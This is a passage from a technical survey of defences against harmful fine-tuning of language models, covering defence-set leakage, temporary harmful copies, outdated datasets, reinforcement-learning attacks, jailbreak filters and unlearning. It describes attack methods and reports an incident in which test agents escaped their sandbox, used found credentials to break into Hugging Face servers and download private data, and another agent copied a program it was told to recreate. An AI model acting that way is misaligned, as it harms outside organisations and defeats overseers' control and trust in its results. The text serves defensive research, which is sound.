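RepNoise, TAR and Booster all train against the harmful answers in a defence set, so the model has no obvious reason to recite them. But another result from Barbero and colleagues is a reason not to rely on this argument. They tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems. Although that training isn't directly designed to make its training questions more likely, the model repeated some of them word for word. The training had raised the probability of some questions a millionfold.

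OLMo 2 was more likely to memorise examples if they occurred often or resembled text from earlier in its training. Material that resembles widely available text may therefore leak more easily than a rare secret, which would limit how much a leak helps an attacker. But a defender who trains on a small secret set many times could lose that advantage.

Barbero and colleagues studied ordinary post-training and included no model trained against harmful answers. Their technique also requires control over the format of the model's input, which users of a hosted service don't normally have, so the risk applies mainly to open-weight releases.

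### Comparing a model before and after

The publisher of an open-weight model may release both an ordinary version and a defended one, or defend a model that other people already have. In either case, an attacker can compare the two versions. For example, IMMA amplified an image generator's response to the protected artist's name, so an attacker who examined the weights could have identified the artist without seeing any of the training pictures.

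Ordinary test questions can reveal which knowledge a language model's defence targets. Li, Pan and colleagues used CUT, an early version of the RMU unlearning method, to reduce the biology and cybersecurity knowledge of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. Its score on WMDP biology fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its chemistry score, which they weren't trying to reduce, fell only from 44.2% to 40.5%. On a general knowledge test, its virology score fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, but its college biology score barely changed. Someone who compared the scores of the two versions could easily tell that the developer had been worried about viruses.

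This reveals the subject but not the facts. Li, Pan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the unlearned model's activations, using half of the WMDP questions for training and the other half for testing. The classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. Fine-tuning on cybersecurity text still brought the cybersecurity score back, so the knowledge may still have been there. The text could have taught the model some of the answers again, but Deeb and Roger's experiment, which ruled out such relearning, also recovered most of the lost knowledge.

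Even that result concerns facts the model learned in its original training. A defence set would leak only if the attacker recovered something the model had learned from the set itself.

### Harmful copies made during training

Some defences create a harmful model on the way to a safer one. This happens when the method trains the model to produce harmful text, even briefly.

| Method | Use of harmful text during training | Temporary weights |
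|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Makes harmful answers less likely and scrambles their activations | No harmful copy |
| Booster | Takes one small step towards harmful answers, then returns | Slightly altered weights |
| Pharmacist | Takes one small step while choosing refusals, then returns | Slightly altered weights |
| TAR | Fine-tunes a copy for up to 64 steps, again and again | A fully attacked copy, at least early on |
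| Vaccine | Uses refusals only | No harmful copy |
| Filtering plus training against removed text | Raises the loss on the removed documents | No harmful copy |

TAR carries the greatest risk because its simulated attacks can be long enough to teach a model hazardous knowledge. Rosati and colleagues later showed that an undefended model can learn hazardous biology in a few dozen steps. The first attacked copies are probably the most dangerous, because the model has not yet learned to resist. Tamirisa and colleagues trained these copies on proxy text, which limits what they could reveal. A developer who used real weapons data would repeatedly create a model with the knowledge the defence is meant to suppress.

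These copies normally exist only in the computer's memory until the next step overwrites them. But training programs often save their progress in case of a crash, and a save made during a simulated attack would leave a harmful model on disk. If the simulated attack trains an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the main model, the saved file is much smaller than a full model and easier to steal. A thief could attach it to the matching model and get the attacked version without any training. The developer can reduce this risk by saving only the defended weights.

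Testing defences creates many more harmful models than the defences themselves do. Hossain and colleagues' search over attack settings comes to 6,720 altered models, although a quarter of the runs used harmless text. All of them started from small open-weight models. Since people already share "uncensored" versions of such models, a leak of one of these copies would give malicious users little extra help. A leaked copy of a powerful unreleased model that had been attacked in testing would help them much more, so the developer would need to guard it at least as carefully as the defence set.

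### A direct test of leakage

None of these experiments tests whether someone could recover a defence set from a model trained against it. Researchers could test this safely with made-up facts, such as the settings for an imaginary machine. They would write 2,000 questions and answers in the same style, randomly choose half as the defence set, and leave the rest out of training.

They would then train separate models with RepNoise, TAR and Booster. They would also train a model in the ordinary way to give the answers, to check whether the test can detect a leak. A separate team would get the weights of the original and defended models, but not the data, and try to recover as many facts as possible. If the team recovered more facts from the defence set than from the unused half, the extra facts must have come from the training. Only answers with the right details would count, because a vague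 resemblance would not help anyone run the machine.

Unlike invented facts, parts of real harmful answers may have appeared in a model's pretraining data, and Barbero and colleagues' results suggest that this makes copying more likely. The researchers could imitate this prior exposure by training the model on some related invented text before they apply the defence. They should also vary the number of passes through the defence set, and repeat the test after fine-tuning each model on other facts about the imaginary machine, in case the defence hides what the model has learned.

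If the team recovered none of the 1,000 facts in the defence set, the true leakage rate would probably be below 0.3%. At that rate, as many as 15 answers from a secret set of 5,000 could still leak.

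## How harmful datasets go out of date and how they are maintained

A defence set can lose its value even if it stays secret. Developers change what they prohibit, models gain new abilities, attackers find new methods, and test questions spread online until models train on them. Each change needs a different fix, and developers can apply most of these only to models they still control.

### Changing policies

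BeaverTails and HEx-PHI date from 2023. In April 2024, MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, published an early version of a safety test (*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*). Less than a year later, *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presented version 1.0, which tests chatbots in 12 categories of harm. Two of these, defamation and intellectual property, have no close match in BeaverTails or HEx-PHI, so a defence set built from either dataset would have few examples of them.

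The newer list also allows things that the older ones prohibit. BeaverTails has categories for lawful lying and one-sided political opinions, but AILuminate has neither. AILuminate accepts medical, legal, financial and electoral advice if the answer includes a suitable warning, so adding one sentence can make a harmful example acceptable. A developer that adopted AILuminate's list but kept an old defence set would make its model resist training that its own policy permits.

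Some labels can become wrong even if the policy stays the same. AILuminate's defamation rule prohibits false and damaging claims about living people, but allows such claims about people who died at least 25 years ago. A correctly labeled example may therefore need to be reviewed again after the person dies.

### More capable models

The marginal uplift from a dataset shrinks as public material improves. Each new open-weight model adds to that material, so an answer that once helped can become trivial. Ghosh and colleagues judge answers by a similar standard, allowing general information that is too indirect to act on, but not obscure facts or a plan of action assembled from available facts. As common knowledge grows, answers that went beyond it in 2023 may no longer do so.

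Better models also create dangers that older sets don't cover. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of weapon design, which GPT-5 might assist but GPT-2 could not. Cybersecurity is another example. In Wallace and colleagues' 2025 test, training on hacking-competition problems added little to gpt-oss's abilities. In July 2026, newer OpenAI models found previously unknown software flaws and used them to break into another company's systems. These were different models in different tests, so the results don't measure a rate of progress, but a defence set based on competition problems in 2025 would have had no examples of such an intrusion.

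### Attacks that use reinforcement learning

The defence sets described so far are designed for attackers who train on harmful answers. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who use reinforcement learning instead. These attackers need harmful questions and a way to score answers, but the model writes the answers.

In one common version of this training, the model writes several answers to a question and each receives a score R. The training then gives answer i a weight of

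Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ

where R̄ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation. Answers with a positive weight become more likely and answers with a negative weight become less likely. If one of four answers scores 1 and the others score 0, the weights are about 1.73 and −0.58. If all four are the same refusal, their scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question.

Feng and colleagues' defence, TokenBuncher, exploits this weakness. It trains the model to give nearly the same safe answer every time someone asks a harmful question, which leaves the attacker few differences to reward. It also adds small random changes to the probabilities of unlikely tokens, so that a model pushed far from its usual answers becomes less capable. TokenBuncher requires harmful questions but no harmful answers.

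In tests on three models and four reinforcement-learning methods, TokenBuncher reduced the harmfulness score by 52.4%. RepNoise and CTRAP, which defend against ordinary harmful fine-tuning, reduced it by 2.7% and 10.1%. These figures come from the TokenBuncher paper, not an independent evaluation. RepNoise also fails against some ordinary fine-tuning attacks, so the change to reinforcement learning may not fully explain its poor result.

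Still, a larger collection of harmful answers may be the wrong defense against this kind of attack. The attack was harder to block than ordinary harmful fine-tuning and did less damage to the model's general abilities. Models attacked this way also did 50.1% better on a test of complex harmful tasks than models attacked in the ordinary way.

*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* describes how attackers can also hide harmful training data inside otherwise harmless examples. This makes the harmful part harder for a filter to isolate.

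### Harm through an agent's actions

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published with a technical report on 26 August 2026, concerns harm that questions and answers can hardly represent. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) could exploit flaws in programs, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. This was not a harmful fine-tuning attack, because nobody had fine-tuned the models to cause the harm.

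According to OpenAI, the agents escaped from their isolated environment through an unknown flaw in a service that supplied software packages. They found login credentials online and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private collections of code. The agents were looking for the solutions to their test tasks. There were 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

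A worker can usually judge a BeaverTails question-answer pair without further context. In this incident, the original task was legitimate, and some of the steps, such as searching a website or leaving a note in a shared folder, would have looked harmless on their own. An example for a defence set would need to record the task, the agent's permissions, each command and its result, and the point at which the agent went too far.

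Question-and-answer sets may still help a little, because a model that can't learn to exploit software is bad at breaking into systems. RepNoise or Booster could in principle also calculate a loss on an agent's commands, since the commands are text. But a security tester with permission uses many of the same commands, so training against them without their context could make the model useless for that work.

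The context also affects what the agent does. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. Examples recorded in one setting may therefore misrepresent how the model behaves in another.

Training had encouraged this behaviour without any harmful text. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It copied the original anyway, and training rewarded the correct result. A customer who fine-tunes a model on badly designed tasks might accidentally teach it the same habit.

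OpenAI now plans to add more training data to discourage agent behaviour that could harm outsiders, and to search for failures that its existing tests miss. These measures apply to OpenAI's own training and may or may not withstand later fine-tuning by someone else.

### Test questions that models have already seen

Public test questions can end up in training data. Yu and colleagues recommend treating this contamination as a safety problem, because a model can do well on familiar questions and badly on new ones. WMDP's biology and chemistry questions have been public since 2024. By August 2025, OpenAI had included them in the training of its attacked version of gpt-oss, so they were no longer a fresh test for that model.

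Suppose an attacked model complies with 60% of new harmful questions but only 10% of those it has learned to refuse. If half the test questions are familiar, the measured rate is

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

The test would then overstate the defence's protection, although every answer had the correct score. (The figures are invented.)

An agent with internet access can have the same advantage without having trained on the questions. The agents in the Hugging Face incident searched for solutions online and downloaded a private dataset from CyberGym, another cybersecurity test. A developer has to keep test solutions away from the model during the test as well as out of its training data.

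### Keeping test questions hidden

MLCommons tries to limit this problem with a practice set and an official set, each containing 12,000 questions, 1,000 per category. Developers can request the full practice set, and a tenth of it is public. MLCommons keeps the official set confidential and has reserve questions that it can swap in to look for signs that developers have fitted their models to the old ones. It also keeps some details of its automatic judge secret, so that nobody can use the judge as a filter and get a perfect score.

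A developer could compare a model's results on old and reserve questions. If 5% of answers break the rules and each set has 1,000 questions, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than two percentage points. A larger gap would suggest that the model had been trained on the old questions or similar ones.

This comparison can't reveal gaps that both sets share. MLCommons drew its practice and official questions at random from one pool, so both sets have the same categories and suppliers. The first version of AILuminate is in English and tests only single exchanges. Its simulated users include people who know a little about getting around safety rules, but no experts. AILuminate also has no answers, so a developer would have to add harmful answers before using it as a defence set for RepNoise or Booster.

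### Training data from a written policy

A developer can replace training data more quickly if it generates the data from a policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic does this for filters that check what users ask and what its models answer. The policy, called a constitution, lists permitted and prohibited content in ordinary language. For example, it might allow explanations of school chemistry and prohibit help with buying restricted chemicals.

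A model without the usual safety training writes questions for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. Further steps translate and paraphrase the examples and add known jailbreak methods. To change what the filters block, the developer edits the list of categories, generates new examples and retrains the filters.

Sharma and colleagues tested this with a new constitution for chemical weapons. In an automated test with jailbreaks that were not in the filters' training data, the model refused more than 95% of attempts with the filters and 14% without them. The filters increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

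A year later, Anthropic had to change the filter as well as the data. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that further testing of the earlier kind of system found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. The replacement used similar generated data, but its filter checked each answer together with the question. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, about half the earlier rate.

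That improvement may be due to chance. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four weaknesses on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The evidence for the final version is stronger. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no one got detailed answers to all eight target questions, and the final version flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

### Rapid response to new attacks

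A written policy describes which subjects to block, but a developer may not know how someone will try to get around the filter. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) propose waiting for a few successful attacks and then quickly blocking similar ones. They tested six jailbreak strategies on three models.

Researchers gave a language model one successful prompt for each attack strategy and had it write 1,000 similar prompts about various harmful subjects. They then trained an input filter on these prompts and on harmless questions. Attacks using the same strategies succeeded 99.6% less often than before, and altered versions succeeded 93.6% less often. Generating more prompts improved the filter greatly, while using a more capable model to write them improved it only modestly.

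In the earlier toy calculation, near-copies of an example added no protection. The generated prompts here keep the attack strategy but vary the subject, which probably helps the filter learn the strategy. A thousand prompts about one subject might help much less.

Rapid response depends on noticing at least one successful attack, which may already have caused serious harm by then. The researchers also chose the altered versions themselves, whereas a real attacker could keep changing a prompt until it got past the updated filter. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) instead has an attacking model search for new strategies while the defending model trains against them. An attacker that can already beat an unchanging defender has little reason to look for new strategies.

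### Filters and defences in the weights

Anthropic's filters and rapid response protect deployed systems from harmful prompts. A company can replace a filter without changing the language model. *LiSA* (2026) also avoids retraining the filter by storing rules from user reports in a separate memory that the operator updates periodically. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) trains an image filter to follow whatever written policy it receives. Its main training data contain 1,908 pairs, each showing the same image with a policy that blocks it and with one that allows it, so the filter can't just memorise which images are bad.

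A filter only has to recognise harmful text, but a defence built into the weights has to make that text hard to learn during later training, so the developer can't update it just by instructing the model to follow a new policy. To add a category, the developer must change the weights again and check whether the model has lost useful abilities or earlier protection.

The methods for making filter data could still help. Sharma and colleagues' process produces harmful questions with compliant answers, the kind of material that RepNoise and Booster use. Peng and colleagues' method could turn one newly discovered example of harmful training data into many. But examples that train a filter well may not protect the weights. Generated answers that work would also need the same access controls as any other dangerous set.

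The provider of a hosted model can repeat this process whenever it finds a gap. If it replaces the base model, it must also deal with customers' existing fine-tuned versions, which still have the old protection. Repeating the customers' fine-tuning on the new base model may weaken the new protection, since even harmless fine-tuning can make a model forget safe behaviour, as *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) notes.

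An open-weight model's defence is fixed at release, even if the publisher later releases a better-defended version. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 15% of what attackers want each year is new and the defence doesn't extend to it. After three years, the old model's defence would cover 61% of what they want. A hosted model updated every six months would never fall below 92%, provided that each update closed the gap. Real changes would be less regular. Old open models also become less attractive as better ones appear, which limits the harm from their outdated protection.

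### Adding categories one after another

Repeated updates help only if new protection doesn't weaken the old. *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (Zheng and Yeh, 2024) provides some evidence from image generators. IMMA protected a model against learning Van Gogh's style but left it able to learn Monet's and Picasso's. The paper's alternative, MIMA, trains against several concepts together.

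In tests on ten groups of two or three concepts, simple joint training on the pooled images reduced the attacked model's success by an average of 11% on the most favourable of three measures, compared with 34% for MIMA. A developer may therefore have to change the training method as well as enlarge the set. Zheng and Yeh trained against all the concepts at once, so their results don't show what happens when a developer adds one later.

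Rosati and colleagues later extended RepNoise with 230 HEx-PHI samples, but this leaves the same question open. A second round of training moves the model's parameters, which could weaken the original protection because a defence such as Booster works only near the parameters where its own training ended.

Research on unlearning gives a more direct, though imperfect, comparison. *ICCU* (2026) sets out goals for repeated unlearning. A new request should not bring back material the model has already unlearned or damage its other abilities, and the order of requests should not affect the result.

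Several methods fail to meet these conditions. *MUSE* (2024) divided a collection of news text into four parts and removed them from models one at a time, and the models became much less useful as the removals accumulated. In *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), some knowledge of earlier books returned as the model unlearned later ones. Each new round of unlearning was in effect fine-tuning on unrelated text, which can recover unlearned knowledge.

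Protecting the model's other knowledge can weaken the unlearning. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), the retained-knowledge score for a method called SimNPO fell by 37.1% between the first and fourth requests. With an added term that separates material to forget from material to keep, it fell by 3.0%, but the forgetting score fell from 0.839 to 0.604. With a weaker version of the term, the retained-knowledge score fell by 87.2%.

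Other results are more encouraging. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) found that forgotten passages stayed forgotten in models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and that later passages took less training to remove. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a newer method gave results close to those of full retraining over five rounds of 80 examples each. Success seems to depend on the method and the material. These experiments measured what the models remembered after each round, but a defence against fine-tuning must still work when an attacker tries to teach the material again. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) addresses this problem by studying how the order of unlearning affects later recovery.

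A developer can also avoid some updates by not keeping a growing list of harms. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a model that forgets everything outside a chosen field, and reports that almost no harmful prompts succeeded against it. This could suit a medical or mathematical assistant but not a general chatbot, and resistance to prompts does not establish resistance to fine-tuning. *CURaTE* (2026) handles new requests quickly by blocking flagged information instead of erasing it. This is more useful for a hosted service than for open weights, where anyone who can remove the block can get the information.

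### Looking for unknown failures

An update can cover only the gaps that someone has noticed. Yu and colleagues classified 210 safety benchmarks by how much researchers already knew about the risks they tested. They found that 170 tested known risks with fixed methods, and 33 searched for new examples of risks that researchers partly understood. Five applied known machine-learning problems to safety, and only two looked for wholly unexpected behaviour.

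They recommend that benchmark designers list what their tests leave out, which only 72 of the 210 did. They also suggest automatic searches that keep altering prompts, tests in which several models interact, and a way for outsiders to submit failures and receive credit. Designers would check each submission and add it to a numbered version of the benchmark, so people could tell which results came before the change.

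The search for attacks that defeat a defence against harmful fine-tuning should vary the training data and method as well as the prompts. Testers could choose their own examples, languages and rewards without seeing the defence set. A developer could then add examples similar to a successful attack, but should keep some versions of that attack out of training to test whether the repair works beyond the added examples.

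### One update cycle

The following cycle combines these practices, but none of these organisations has published it as a procedure. Suppose a company has a defence set based on BeaverTails and adds defamation to its policy in 2026.

1. **Trigger.** The policy change starts the update. A newly discovered attack, a more capable model or a gap between results on old and reserve questions could also start one.

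2. **Gathering.** The company defines prohibited defamation and writes down similar things that it allows, such as accurate criticism. It checks newer datasets, perhaps starting with the online catalogue that Röttger and colleagues plan to keep updating. Writers produce 100 questions about invented people, and several models turn them into 2,000 questions and answers in different styles and languages. The company buys another 300 from a separate supplier and uses them only for testing.

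3. **Screening.** Reviewers remove refusals, near-copies and anything that overlaps with the test questions. Two people check a sample of the labels. They also look for real people's names, because a model may have added some, and mark any claim that would need a new label if the facts changed.

4. **Retraining.** The company returns to the model as it was before the first defence and trains against the old and new examples together. This costs more than continuing from the defended model, but gives the old examples a place in the final round of training. The company also includes refusals and ordinary text to preserve the model's other behaviour.

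5. **Testing.** The company attacks both the previous defended model and the new one, with data it did not use for training. It leaves intellectual property out of the defence set to measure protection on a withheld category.

| Test | Sign of trouble | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Old categories, fresh questions | The new model is easier to attack than the previous one | Use more old examples or change the training method |
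| Defamation, from the separate supplier | The new model resists its own examples but not these | Find examples from more sources |
| Intellectual property, withheld | The new model is no harder to attack than the previous one | List it as a gap and consider adding it |
| Harmless fine-tuning | The model learns poorly or stops refusing | Weaken the defence or improve the refusal set |

Three harmful test sets, two attack methods, three learning rates and three random seeds make 54 attacks on each model, or 108 in all. The attack methods should include reinforcement learning as well as ordinary fine-tuning. The company also has to check that low scores come from safe answers and not from a damaged model.

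6. **Release.** If the new model passes, the company records the version of the policy and dataset, the test results and the known gaps. It retires test questions that have become public and keeps a new reserve for the next cycle. A company that hosts the model can start again when someone finds another failure. A publisher of open weights has to do as much of this searching as it can before release, because later cycles will protect only its later models.
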